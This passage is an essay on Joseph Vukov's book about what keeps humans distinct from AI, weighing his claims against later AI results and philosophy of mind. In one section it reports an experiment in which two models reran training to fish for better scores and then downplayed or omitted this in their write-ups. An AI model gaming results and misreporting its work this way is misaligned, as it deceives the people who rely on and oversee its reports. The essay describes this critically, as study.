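# Joseph Vukov's Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence

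## What is the book, and how does it explain artificial intelligence?

*Staying Human in an Era of Artificial Intelligence* is a book by Joseph Vukov, a Catholic philosopher at Loyola University Chicago. It is about what human beings are and which parts of their lives they should keep for themselves as artificial intelligence (AI) spreads. New City Press published the 158-page paperback on 20 June 2024. Many of the opening examples come from ChatGPT, the chatbot that the American company OpenAI released in late 2022.

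Vukov's faculty page, Loyola University Chicago's *Joseph M. Vukov, PhD*, lists him as an associate professor of philosophy and associate director of the university's Hank Center for the Catholic Intellectual Heritage. He also belongs to an AI research group of the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. His research is at the intersection of ethics, neuroscience and the philosophy of mind, according to Loyola's *Vukov Published by New City Press*. He had already written *Navigating Faith and Science* (2022) and *The Perils of Perfection* (2023), which is about human enhancement. People's reaction to chatbots prompted the new book. In an interview recalled in Crux's *Amid challenges to stay human* (2026), he explained that what chatbots produced looked like things a person had made, and he began to ask what the Catholic tradition says about what makes us human.

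The book appears in New City Press's Magenta series, which is named after the colour between red and blue. The press is part of Focolare Media, a ministry of the Focolare Movement in North America. Focolare is a mainly Catholic lay movement that Chiara Lubich founded in Trento, Italy, in 1943, and its ideal is unity among people. In the preface, the series editor, Charles Camosy, complains that American culture treats every moral question as either liberal or conservative, and that the Church has started to do the same. He wants to avoid a similar split over AI, between people who think it is the best thing ever and people who think it is the beginning of the end. Vukov finds both fear and excitement "well-merited".

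Vukov writes primarily for Catholics, though he says that others can readily adopt his view. He assumes no training in philosophy or computing, jokes often, and keeps each of the ten chapters short enough to read in a lunch break. "Learning Machines" explains AI, and "Doing Right By AI" takes up the ethical questions. "Turing's Test" and "The Functionalist's Folly" take their titles from debates about the mind. The Turing test is Alan Turing's 1950 proposal to ask whether a machine can pass for a human in written conversation, and functionalism is the view that a mental state is whatever does a certain job, regardless of what it is made of. After "Zoomed Out", the titles turn to simulated experience with "Simulated Realities", "The Experience Machine" and "Experiences Embodied". The experience machine is the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user any experience on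 demand. The last two chapters are "The Human Person in an Age of AI" and "Humanizing the Future". The book builds to the claim that human beings are "embodied yet also ensouled" while an algorithm is neither.

Focolare Media offers the front matter, the introduction, and chapter 1 free online. Public evidence about the other nine chapters comes from the introduction's preview of the argument, reviews, Vukov's articles, and interviews, including those with the Catholic newspaper The Tablet and the Jesuit podcast AMDG (*Does AI Make You Less Human?*).

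### From puppy photos to ChatGPT

Vukov takes his definition of AI from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD defines an AI system as a machine that infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, content, a recommendation or a decision. The system does this for explicit or implicit objectives, and its output can affect the physical or the virtual world. Vukov stresses the word "machine". He also concludes from the mention of objectives that people always build an AI for a purpose, and much of the chapter depends on this conclusion.

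Vukov then walks the reader through building a program that sorts photographs. A phone holds pictures of a puppy named Jack and pictures of mountains, and its owner wants to separate them. The programmer starts with an untrained program, which sorts at random, and gives it training data, a large batch of pictures that a person has already labelled. The program guesses, the labels show where it guessed wrong, and its internal settings change a little. After many rounds it sorts well, and the owner can use it on unlabelled photographs. Computer scientists call this process supervised learning. Vukov likens it to the way feedback gradually shapes a toddler's babbling into words.

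To explain what changes inside the program, Vukov asks the reader to imagine steering a plane north-northeast from a cockpit full of tiny knobs, without knowing what any of them does. The knobs stand for parameters, the numbers inside an AI system that training adjusts, and a large system has billions of them. Turning Knob 1314 alters the effect of Knob 1502, so nobody can keep track. A patient pilot can still keep turning knobs until the plane flies the right way, but he won't know why it works. The programmer is worse off than the pilot, since the program turned the knobs by itself.

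Vukov's picture of the dials is a good one, but he is wrong that in large systems they turn "more or less at random". At each step, the training procedure calculates whether slightly increasing each dial, or parameter, would raise or lower the error on the current examples. It then moves all the parameters a small distance in the direction that lowers the error. The rule is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for the parameters, L for the error, ∇L for the direction in which the error grows fastest, and η for the size of the step. Random turning would never work with a billion dials. Engineers know the rule behind every turn and can read every final setting, but they can't explain what all those settings do together.

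Vukov says ChatGPT differs from the photo sorter in three ways. Its task is far more complex. It is generative AI, which means it produces new material, whereas the sorter only classifies existing photos. It is also a large language model (LLM), a program that learned to produce text by training on a vast amount of it. Vukov lists millions of e-books, much of Reddit, all of Wikipedia and snapshots of the internet from the non-profit Common Crawl. A sorter that must also recognise selfies and pizzas needs more labelled pictures and more knobs, and a program that writes essays needs vastly more data and knobs. Vukov credits the recent leap to the transformer, the design that the T in GPT stands for. He says a phone's email app can predict how a sentence will end, and a transformer can do the same for a whole essay on Jane Austen.

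Vukov still thinks ChatGPT has the sorter's weaknesses: it does only the task its makers built it for, it knows only its training data, and nobody can see how it works. He was describing the systems of 2023 and early 2024, and some of these claims have held up much better than others.

### Only one task?

The photo sorter can't handle a selfie. Vukov compares asking it for anything except puppies and mountains to ordering axes from a Model T assembly line. ChatGPT's task, he says, is to produce text that looks as if a person wrote it. People also use language to tell the truth, to guide someone through a job, and to mean something. So ChatGPT's recipe will look like a recipe but may taste awful, and its college essay will look like an essay but may lack accuracy or any personal reflection.

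Vukov's main example is a short poem that he asked ChatGPT to write about nostalgia for a simpler time. ChatGPT produced four rhymed stanzas titled "Yearning for Simpler Days". He thinks the idea that "memories hold eternal youth" is decent, but he finds the rest cheesy. He compares the rhymes to a third-grader's and asks where "the path that goes" goes. He calls the result a "poem-shaped object" and says it fails because nobody trained ChatGPT to write insightful poetry, only text that looks human.

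The criticism of the poem is fair, but the explanation is less convincing. Good poems are also human-looking text, so a model that imitates human writing better ought to write better poems, and the clichés may show only that this model imitated it poorly. Before OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, it also had people rank the model's answers and adjusted the model towards the ones they preferred, so the target was already closer to "an answer that people like" than to "text that looks human".

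Readers did like such poems when they did not know the source. In a 2024 study in the journal *Scientific Reports*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery showed non-expert readers poems by famous poets alongside ChatGPT's imitations of them. The readers picked out the AI poems 46.6 per cent of the time, slightly worse than chance, and rated them higher for rhythm and beauty. Porter and Machery suspected that readers preferred the AI poems because they were simpler and easier to follow, which fits fairly well with Vukov's complaint about predictable rhymes. They also found that readers rated a poem lower when told that an AI had written it, and Vukov knew he was reading AI poetry. Because the study tested non-experts, it does not show how practised readers of poetry would judge.

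The evidence on creative work is more anecdotal for newer models. The commentator Ethan Mollick tried Claude Fable 5.2, a model from the AI company Anthropic, before its release in November 2026 and asked it for the most impressive thing he could share with his readers. Mollick (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that it produced a video with a twist ending on the first attempt. He rated the video at about the level of a human expert, though he also knew that the model had made it.

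Outside the arts, the assembly-line comparison no longer fits. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that one underlying model designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics, and put the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into computer-checkable form in 30 hours. The Remote Labor Index is a broader measure, which tests AI agents on real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 per cent when the index appeared in October 2025. Less than a year later, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* put Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of Fable 5.2, at 15.8 per cent, roughly double the score of the next-best model.

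Fable 5 still fell below a professional's standard on more than four in five projects, though Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report how leading models did on work from the research group Epoch AI's own staff, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two averaged 65 per cent of the marks. Hong (2026) repeated the exercise with six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. Mollick calls this uneven profile "jagged", meaning that the models are expert in many areas but well behind people in others.

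A defender of Vukov could reply that the task was always "produce text", which includes proofs and circuit designs, but his claim would then rule out almost nothing that a person can do at a keyboard. A weaker form of his classroom advice still holds. Skill at one task is poor evidence of skill at another, so users have to check each kind of work separately.

### Only its training data?

Vukov writes that a program's training data are its whole world. The photo sorter was trained only on photos of Jack and some mountains, so it can't identify a cat or a Ferrari. ChatGPT was trained mostly on the internet, which "is not the entire world".

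Taken strictly, this claim is false even for the photo sorter, which is meant to sort pictures it has never seen. Vukov partly concedes this when he says that the sorter might do well with somebody else's dog. A more careful version would be that a system becomes less reliable as cases look less like its training examples. Open problems in mathematics seriously challenge that version, because nobody's training data contain the solutions.

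In November 2026 Anthropic released an AI-written proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about the difficulty of certain calculations that had been open since the late 1970s. The permanent of a square grid of numbers with n rows is found by choosing one number from each row, with no two in the same column, multiplying them together, and adding up the products for every possible choice. The determinant is the same sum with minus signs on half of the products, assigned by a fixed rule, and it has a well-known shortcut. Nobody knew whether the permanent had one too. According to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, the proof shows that computing the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes at least about 2^(c·(log n)^(4/3)) steps, for some constant c above zero. This eventually exceeds any polynomial n^k, which equals 2^(k·log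 n), however large k is, so the permanent has no shortcut of the kind that the determinant has.

The new proof was built from existing ideas. In his post, Fortnow traces it to a variant of a tool of the mathematician Volker Strassen and to diagonalization, a technique Fortnow surveyed in 2000. The proof makes essentially no use of algebraic geometry, the basis of a prominent human research programme on the problem. A system that could only repeat its sources would be unlikely to take a different approach from theirs.

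OpenAI had already released 722 manuscripts a month earlier that solve 372 open problems, Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026), though the AI had solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it received. In 2022, Fortnow's distant dream was a system that could fill in the details of his proofs. He admits in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that he failed to imagine AI finding the proofs itself within five years. He still believes that P versus NP, the most famous problem in his field, needs new techniques that AI will not come up with on its own. People who follow the mathematics still accept roughly that much of Vukov's limit: AI can recombine what is in the literature but may not be able to go beyond it.

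An experiment at Epoch AI came close to testing this directly. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked two models to invent a method for post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned from text. They compared the results with a technique from a recent paper by human researchers, which neither model had seen, in which an AI teaches itself from its past mistakes. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older methods, achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous reading and 15 per cent after a correction for its slower training. Claude Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

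So far this favours Vukov, but Owen and Bye also tried newer models whose training data probably included the paper. GPT-6 Astra scored best, mostly from memory, they judged, but still fell short of the original result. Having the answer in the training data helped but wasn't enough, and Owen and Bye conclude that carrying out an idea is a bottleneck, as well as having one. The experiment also shows how far the technology has moved from the photo sorter. The experimenters had to cut the models off from the internet because a current system can look up what it never learned, and the technique being tested has a model learn from its own attempts, which no person collected in advance.

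### Can its makers see how it works?

Vukov returns to his cockpit example, now with ten thousand times as many dials. He says the builders of such a system can recognise success but find it "near impossible" to say how the system achieves it or what side effects may follow. This is the claim that surprises newcomers most, and it has held up best.

Interpretability research works on this problem, and "near impossible" is now a little too strong. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced what happens inside a small Claude model when it writes a rhyming couplet. Before starting the second line, the model had already selected candidate words to end it. When the researchers suppressed one of those words, the model wrote a line that ended with another. They reported that their method gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter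 of the prompts they tried.

Unlike the ChatGPT of Vukov's chapter, current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people can read it. Owen and Bye read the transcripts of their two models, both of which had rerun nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. The transcripts showed that both models had recognised that this would inflate the result. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", a checkpoint being a saved version of the model in training. Its final write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Even with this evidence, Owen and Bye could not tell how far the behaviour was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherence.

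The opacity matters less when someone can check the output by other means. Lean, a proof-checking program, can verify Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP line by line, so a mathematician can rely on it without knowing how the model found it. Owen and Bye had no such checker for the research write-ups and had to go through every result by hand.

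## What does the book say makes human beings different from AI?

No proof checker can settle Vukov's main question, which is whether a machine that produced everything a person can produce would be anything like a person. He thinks it would not. In the introduction, Vukov outlines an argument that comes to four steps:

1. AI-made memes, pictures, essays and poems seem to lack something, even (and especially) when they copy the real thing well.
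2. Many views of human nature, or "anthropologies", can't explain what is missing. On those views, a good enough imitation of human life ought to be good enough.
3. A Catholic view can explain it. Human beings are embodied, meaning that the body is part of what they are, and they are also ensouled. An algorithm is neither.
4. Any AI copy of human intelligence will therefore remain artificial, however good it gets.

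A reader who already holds the Catholic view can go straight from the third step to the fourth. The first two steps are for everyone else. In them, Vukov starts from a feeling he thinks nearly everyone shares and argues that the Catholic view best explains it. The argument therefore depends on that feeling being reliable and on the rival explanations failing.

### Functionalism and the Turing test

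The chief rival to Vukov's view is functionalism, which he calls "the leading theory of mind today" (quoted in Hurd 2025, National Catholic Reporter). He is right if "leading" means most popular. When David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2020, 33 per cent favoured functionalism about consciousness and 22 per cent favoured dualism, the second most popular view.

For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing, a wish for it to stop, and more care next time. Nerve cells fill this role in people. If silicon chips filled the same role in a machine, the machine would be in pain too, just as one program can run on two different computers. This definition of pain requires neither flesh nor a soul. If a machine had all the right states, with all the right causes and effects, a functionalist would reject Vukov's claim that there was still "something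 missing."

Hurd explains functionalism as the belief that a robot with the same outputs as a human is the same as a human. That is closer to behaviourism, an older view that looks only at behaviour, while functionalists also care about what happens between input and output. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to every possible conversation of a certain length and looks each one up. It would talk well without reasoning, and a functionalist can deny that it has a mind. So a functionalist can agree with Vukov that an AI lacks something, and can look for what is missing in how the system works inside. This weakens the second step of Vukov's argument.

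Alan Turing's test looks only at behaviour. In "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), he proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years the average judge would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of getting it right after five minutes. He expected the objection that a machine could write a sonnet without feeling anything, and answered that nobody can feel another person's feelings either. We politely assume other people think, he said, because they talk as if they do. Philosophy Talk's *Beyond the Turing Test* presents the argument that a judge who takes a computer for a human has only been fooled, and the reply that conversation is also how we come to believe in other people's minds.

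### The experience machine

Vukov traces both functionalism and the Turing test to a mistake he calls Gnosticism, the belief that people are really immaterial beings whose bodies don't matter. Historians use the word for a group of religious movements in the early Christian centuries, many of which saw the material world as a prison for the spirit. In an excerpt from his book, published in Church Life Journal as *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded*, Vukov argues against Gnosticism in his sense using a thought experiment from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974).

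In Vukov's version, an operator programs your favourite experiences into a machine and connects it to your nervous system. You forget that you are inside it. It costs almost nothing and your friends and family can plug in too, but you can never leave, whereas Nozick let his users out every two years to choose their next experiences. Vukov says that one or two students in each class would plug in and that the idea horrifies the rest. In the 2020 survey of philosophers, 77 per cent leaned towards refusing and 13 per cent towards accepting.

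Nozick gave three reasons for refusing the machine, which Vukov illustrates from his own life. People want to do things, and Vukov wants to catch a northern pike, not just feel one on the line. They want to be a certain kind of person, such as someone who really is close to God. They also want contact with a deeper reality than a programmer can supply. Vukov thinks these reasons don't go deep enough. He argues that simulated experience could satisfy us only if we were beings that could do without bodies and surroundings. He compares us with angels, which in Christian tradition are pure intellects. A buffet or a hard hike wouldn't satisfy an angel, because what satisfies a being depends on what it is. Our refusal of the machine therefore suggests that we are bodily beings.

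That last inference is weak. An angel could also refuse the machine, since it would presumably want to know God, not just to have the experience of knowing him. Nozick's example counts against the view that only experiences matter, but someone can reject that view and still believe that people are pure spirits.

The refusal may also be weaker evidence than it seems that people care most about contact with reality. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine that they were already in the machine and could leave. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 per cent chose to stay, as did half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If contact with reality mattered most, far more of them should have left. De Brigard concluded that people partly just prefer the life they are used to.

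Vukov's label is also awkward, because most functionalists are materialists who don't believe in spirits. They do share his Gnostics' belief that a mind doesn't need any particular body. *The Anthropological and Moral Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, an article in the religion and science journal *Zygon*, draws a similar connection. It argues that AI's successes have strengthened both the habit of valuing the mind over the body and the belief that thinking is the same process in a human and in a machine.

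### One being, not two

The Catholic alternative is that soul and body make up a single nature. This is the teaching of the Catechism, the Church's official summary of its doctrine, which calls the soul the "form" of the body. Vukov told The Tablet that "we are our bodies" and that the body is not "something that houses our immaterial soul".

Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian behind this language, took the idea of form from Aristotle. A thing's form is what makes its matter into the kind of thing it is. Aristotle wrote that asking whether soul and body are one is like asking whether a piece of wax and its shape are one. For Aquinas, the soul is what makes a human body alive and human, and a corpse is a human body in name only. René Descartes later treated mind and body as two separate things, which meant that a mind could in principle move to another body. Aquinas did not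 think of the soul as a separate occupant that could move in this way.

Aquinas also believed that the soul survives death, whereas the shape of a piece of wax is lost when the wax melts. He argued that understanding, unlike sight, is not the work of any bodily organ, so the soul that understands can exist without the body. But he did not think a surviving soul was a whole person. He wrote "My soul is not I" in a commentary on St Paul, and he held that a person is complete again only at the resurrection. Critics have long suspected that the soul can't both belong to the body as a shape belongs to wax and exist without it.

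Vukov applied this view in a 2023 interview for America Magazine, in which he and the Loyola biologist Michael Burns questioned Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google had fired after he suggested publicly that its chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Lemoine pointed out that LaMDA claimed to have a soul and to remember earlier versions of itself. Vukov replied that memory and sentience are not the most important part of what Catholics mean by a soul, because someone in a vegetative state or with severe amnesia is still the same person with the same body and soul. He added that it "doesn't quite make sense" to speak of a soul in anything other than a human body.

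Lemoine, who was raised Catholic, brought up angels and animals. Aquinas can account for both, but in ways that limit Vukov's claims. Aquinas thought that every living thing has a soul, including a dog or an oak, but that only the human soul can understand and survive death. Vukov's remark is therefore true only of human souls. Catholics also believe that angels are intelligent and have no bodies, so they can't conclude that something lacks intelligence merely because it lacks a body. They can conclude at most that its intelligence isn't human, which is all Vukov claims in the fourth step of his argument, read strictly.

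### Worth and intelligence

According to CatholicPhilly's *As AI ascends, humans must keep it real* (2025), Vukov said at a talk that year that AI makes it natural to ask, "Are we special in ways other than what AI can do?" Part of his answer is that human worth never depended on what anyone can do. He told The Tablet that Catholics think of humans as rational animals but are careful never to measure a person's worth by intelligence. In this view, human dignity comes from God, so a newborn or a dying patient has as much of it as a professor, and an AI that outperformed every professor at everything would not change that.

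Vukov later described the difference in more detail in a November 2025 lecture. According to St. John's University's *Staying Human* (2025), he said that human intelligence involves embodiment, relationships, an orientation towards truth, and a capacity for willing, choosing and desiring, and that a "predictive tool" has none of these.

Recent AI challenges what Vukov says about truth more than any other item on this list. The two models that fished for better scores at Epoch AI fit his description quite well. The AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP fits it less well, because a proof checker accepts only correct proofs. Vukov can still answer that a system may produce truths without wanting them, but then the difference depends entirely on "wanting", which is very hard to observe from outside.

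The list is also in tension with what he says about worth. A patient in a vegetative state seeks no truth and makes no choices, so if each item were a test that individuals had to pass, the patient would fail along with the chatbot. Vukov needs the list to describe human nature, not what a particular person can currently do. Aquinas's account allows this, because on that account an injury can block a person's powers without removing the soul they belong to. A reader who rejects the account needs another basis for equal worth, such as human rights law, which protects people regardless of intelligence and doesn't mention souls.

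### What if nobody can tell the difference?

Vukov starts from the feeling that what AI produces lacks something, and experiments now show that people are poor at detecting AI in conversation. Christian Research Institute's *Consciousness, AI, and the Imago Dei* describes a University of California San Diego study in which people did no better than chance at identifying GPT-4 after five minutes. Two researchers there, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, then ran Turing's three-way version of the test with 284 students and paid online volunteers for *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). In each round, a judge chatted with a person and an AI system at the same time for five minutes, then had to say which was the person.

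| System | How often judges chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, told to play a character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with basic instructions | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, with basic instructions | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, with basic instructions | 21% |

GPT-4.5 was told to play a shy young person who knew internet slang, and judges picked it as the human far more often than they picked the actual human. Five minutes of mostly small talk is a shallow test, and the models did much worse without the character. But these models are more than a year old, and if a judge could sense that a soul was missing, five minutes should have been enough.

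Vukov could reply that the flaw he means needn't be visible. He writes that the feeling that something is missing is strongest when the AI succeeds, which suggests he means something like what is wrong with a perfect forgery. A flawless imitation of a letter from your mother lacks something even if you never find out, because she didn't write it. That is reasonable to care about, and it would also explain why the readers in Porter and Machery's study marked poems down when they learned that an AI wrote them. But if people feel that something is missing only after they learn that a machine was involved, the feeling comes from what they already believe about machines and can't be independent evidence for those beliefs.

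Vukov would do better to borrow an argument from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, whose *AI and Consciousness* (2025) has a chapter on mimicry. A person's talk about pain is good evidence of pain because pain usually causes such talk. A language model produces similar talk because its training rewarded it for matching human text. We can therefore infer little from the resemblance about what lies behind it, just as a bird can infer little about whether a butterfly is poisonous from warning colours copied from another species. This argument doesn't depend on humans having a special feeling or a soul, and it works even if nobody can tell what AI produces from what people produce. It removes the main reason for thinking that AI lacks nothing humans have, but it doesn't show that AI lacks something.

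### Would a robot body change the answer?

Vukov told The Tablet that "right now" an AI doesn't have a body, which might suggest that putting one in a robot could remove this difference from humans. Burns raised the possibility with Lemoine, who said engineers were already building such a robot, with live vision and perhaps a sense of touch.

Adding cameras and motors to an AI would not make it embodied in Vukov's sense. Engineers could copy its program from one robot to another, so the robot would only house the program, and Vukov says a human body is not that kind of housing. Engineers also could not give the AI a soul. The Jesuit philosopher Philip Larrey said at a Chicago conference that "only God can be responsible for the creation of the soul", according to Gervasini's *DePaul University conference on Pope Leo draws conversation about AI, human dignity* (2026).

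Turing answered this in 1950. He wrote that parents don't create their children's souls but provide "mansions" for the souls that God creates, and that the builders of thinking machines might do the same. The Church agrees with him about parents. The weakness in his answer is the word "mansions", which implies that a soul moves into a finished body. If a soul is what makes a body alive, it can't move into a machine that isn't alive. A manufactured organism that grew, healed and died would be a much harder case for Vukov, but it wouldn't be an algorithm.

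### What would a functionalist say?

A functionalist can challenge Vukov with a thought experiment that David Chalmers developed in 1995. Surgeons replace your brain cells one by one with chips that do exactly the same job, until none of the originals are left. You talk and act as before throughout. If something essential is gone by the end, it is hard to say when it went, because it seems odd that a single chip could remove it and equally odd that it could fade while you keep insisting that you feel fine.

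Vukov could reply that the soul isn't one of the brain's parts, so it makes no sense to ask which chip replaced it. For him, the question is when the patient stops being a living human organism, and a living human still differs from a machine even if the boundary between them is unclear. He could also point out that nobody built ChatGPT by copying a brain cell by cell. Both replies are fair, but the second is only about today's systems, so it doesn't support his claim that AI will "inevitably" remain artificial.

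Functionalists also have some evidence from inside AI systems. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, has spoken of internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and says he doesn't know what that means. National Catholic Register's *No, AI Isn’t Conscious. But Saying So Invites Further Discernment* quotes him and then gives a reason a Catholic could doubt that AI is conscious. If human consciousness depends on a soul that God creates directly, an artificial process seems fundamentally different. A functionalist would say that a state that does everything fear does is fear, while Vukov wouldSee it as a copy of fear that nobody feels. Loyola University Chicago's summary of his book says that AI lacks subjective experience. Neither side can prove its case by describing the state in more detail, because they disagree about what such a description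 would leave out.

A reader who doesn't believe in souls can still agree that bodies matter and that current AI has nothing like a human mind. The philosopher John Searle, who didn't believe in souls, held that consciousness is a biological process like digestion, and that a computer simulation of it is no more conscious than a simulated storm is wet. The word "inevitably" is harder to accept without the soul, because it requires some other proof that no machine could ever do what a living brain does.

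### What AI is and what it can do

Vukov said in his 2025 lecture that AI is not an intelligence. Chalmers, in a 2019 interview that Commonweal quotes, defines intelligence as what a system can do and adds that it need not involve consciousness. By his definition, a program that solves open problems is very intelligent, whether or not it has an inner life. He and Vukov could agree on every fact about such a program and still disagree about whether to call it intelligent.

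Vukov's argument therefore gives no reason to expect AI to stop improving, or to be safe. Christian Research Institute's *Digital Souls* makes the same point for Christians who think a conscious computer is impossible. Its example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes while automated trading programs bought and sold. Vukov has become more worried about AI, though his view of what it is hasn't changed. In 2026 he told Crux that two years earlier he had thought mostly about shopping, media and fake news, and that AI's spread into work and warfare had made the problem much more pressing.

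## What does the book advise readers to do?

When he wrote the book, Vukov expected AI to do much of its damage in ordinary life. In the introduction, he warns that it can worsen existing social problems, further divide a polarised society, and spread distrust within communities and personal relationships. He also warns that it can take over activities people ought to keep for themselves. He thinks AI can make people forget what they are, more than any earlier technology could, especially if they start using it without a firm idea of what a human being is.

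In *Stay human as AI joins humanity*, a newspaper column published six weeks after the book, Vukov (2024) explains how this could happen without anyone intending it. He rejects the idea of a cyborg takeover and worries instead that Amazon, YouTube and advertisers use AI to predict what people want, and that the predictions then help shape what they want. Each time, people give up a little of their judgement in return for a funny video or a new pair of jeans.

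Vukov advises readers to go through their daily tasks and decide which they can cede to an algorithm and which they should keep, rather than shunning AI or adopting it wholesale. He suggests looking at personal letters, office work, fitness tracking and running a household. He also calls for "personal and legal bumpers", though he names no particular law in the introduction.

### Which tasks to keep

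In the first chapter, Vukov assures his students that he wrote their recommendation letters himself, though ChatGPT can write one in seconds. He also imagines a thank-you note from a Cousin Magnus, whose relatives can no longer tell whether he wrote it himself. Vukov admits that ChatGPT's sympathy notes rival people's best efforts, but a note from Magnus matters because he stopped to think about the person he was thanking.

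Vukov gave most of his other examples after the book came out. In 2024 he told The Tablet that the key to staying human is "quiet personal acts of resistance", such as writing a thank-you note or an email yourself when an AI could do it faster. At a talk in autumn 2025, which CatholicPhilly covered, he suggested asking a friend for book recommendations even though Amazon's are very good, because asking helps keep up the friendship. He also suggested driving without GPS.

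His reason for asking the friend is clear, but his reason for giving up GPS, which is to keep doing things "in very human ways", is vague, since getting lost is also very human. A better reason is that drivers who find their own way learn the place they live in. In a 2020 study of 50 regular drivers, the neuroscientists Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot found that those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. They retested only 13 of the drivers three years later, so the evidence that GPS use worsened their memory is weak.

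In his column, Vukov recommends AI to writers who want ideas, word choices or metaphors. He also thinks it could make health care more effective, but warns that careless use could reduce a patient to a collection of data.

### Why there are no red lines

Vukov told The Tablet that nobody does something "horribly wrong" by crossing a particular line with AI. For him, the question is what kind of people we want to be. In June 2026, he similarly told Crux Now that it would be very strange to call taking a recommendation from Amazon a sin. The harm builds up as AI takes away small parts of our agency and relationships. This resembles Aristotle's view that people form their characters through repeated actions.

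No single choice seems worth resisting. The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar problem in 1990. A man wears a device that gives him an electric current. Each week he can turn it up one notch and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it down. He can't feel the difference between one notch and the next, so he always has a reason to go on. He ends up in such pain that he would return all the money to be rid of it. Quinn's solution was to choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even when one more notch looks like a good deal.

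Someone who judges each thank-you note separately is in much the same position, since one AI-written note does almost no harm. Vukov's advice therefore works better as a set of personal rules than as a decision to make each time. His example of the friend is already such a rule, because he would keep asking the friend even when Amazon's suggestions were better.

Vukov is stricter about the Church's use of AI. He told The Tablet that the Church could no more avoid AI entirely than it could avoid the internet, but his answer was a "pretty clear no" on using large language models for documents, commentaries or homilies. He gave no reason in the published interview. A homily is the sermon at Mass, and the preacher usually knows the congregation, so an AI-written one would raise the doubt about Cousin Magnus in front of the whole parish. It is less clear whether Vukov would object to a priest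 who writes his own homily and asks an AI to shorten it.

### Simulated experience and the sacraments

Vukov has tried some of the technology he worries about. In the introduction, he describes using virtual-reality goggles to play "basketball" with a friend across town and to attend a church whose members logged in from around the world. At the 2025 talk, he said that AI is speeding up a general shift from real experiences to simulated ones, which software can tailor to each person.

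Vukov sees a particular danger in this for Catholics. They believe that God meets people above all in the sacraments, rites such as baptism and the Eucharist, and Vukov said that the sacraments "meet us in our humanity". The rites use water, oil, bread and wine, and people must be physically present. Someone who spends less time on bodily, shared activities may find it harder to appreciate them. *The Church and Internet*, a 2002 Vatican document, had already stated that there are no sacraments on the internet, but Vukov is more concerned with what people get used to during the rest of the week. The opposite of what he predicts could also happen, because people who are tired of screens might value a rite with real bread and other people more.

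### Efficiency, profit and the poor

Alignment usually means the fit between an AI system's goals and what people want, or ought to want, from it. In his November 2025 lecture at St. John's University, Vukov applied the idea to the people who choose those goals. He said things go wrong when "our value alignment gets off" and we pursue efficiency at the expense of more human values. He argued that, in practice, AI tools often serve efficiency and profit instead of human dignity.

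If an online shop's recommendation system sells more shoes, as the shop wants, an engineer might call it well aligned. Vukov could still call it misaligned, because the shop's goal is bad for its customers. This is a useful correction to accounts of alignment that leave out whose wishes count. But even a hospital that sincerely wanted to protect its patients' dignity would need a system that did what it was asked, and the models that fished for better scores at Epoch AI show that it might not.

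Vukov also applied to AI the "preferential option for the poor", the Catholic principle that decisions should consider poor and vulnerable people first. He said that society had adopted AI without giving the vulnerable any option, "let alone a preferential option". He acknowledged that anyone with a phone can use ChatGPT for free, but said that AI tools are still distributed unequally and often unjustly.

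Vukov was more welcoming of AI in education, and told the same audience that some of the AI tools companies pitch to universities might improve teaching. In March 2026, he discussed what AI can and can't do, and how to keep teaching human, on Baylor University's podcast for teachers. In his own classes, he explains to students what ChatGPT can and can't do. In the 2024 column, he argued that AI would be much less useful to a student with a last-minute essay, because the essay needs someone to form it. That argument is now outdated, because current models can write a coherent essay from a one-line request. Teachers need a different argument for writing without AI, and the obvious one is that students learn by writing.

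### What do people lose when AI writes for them?

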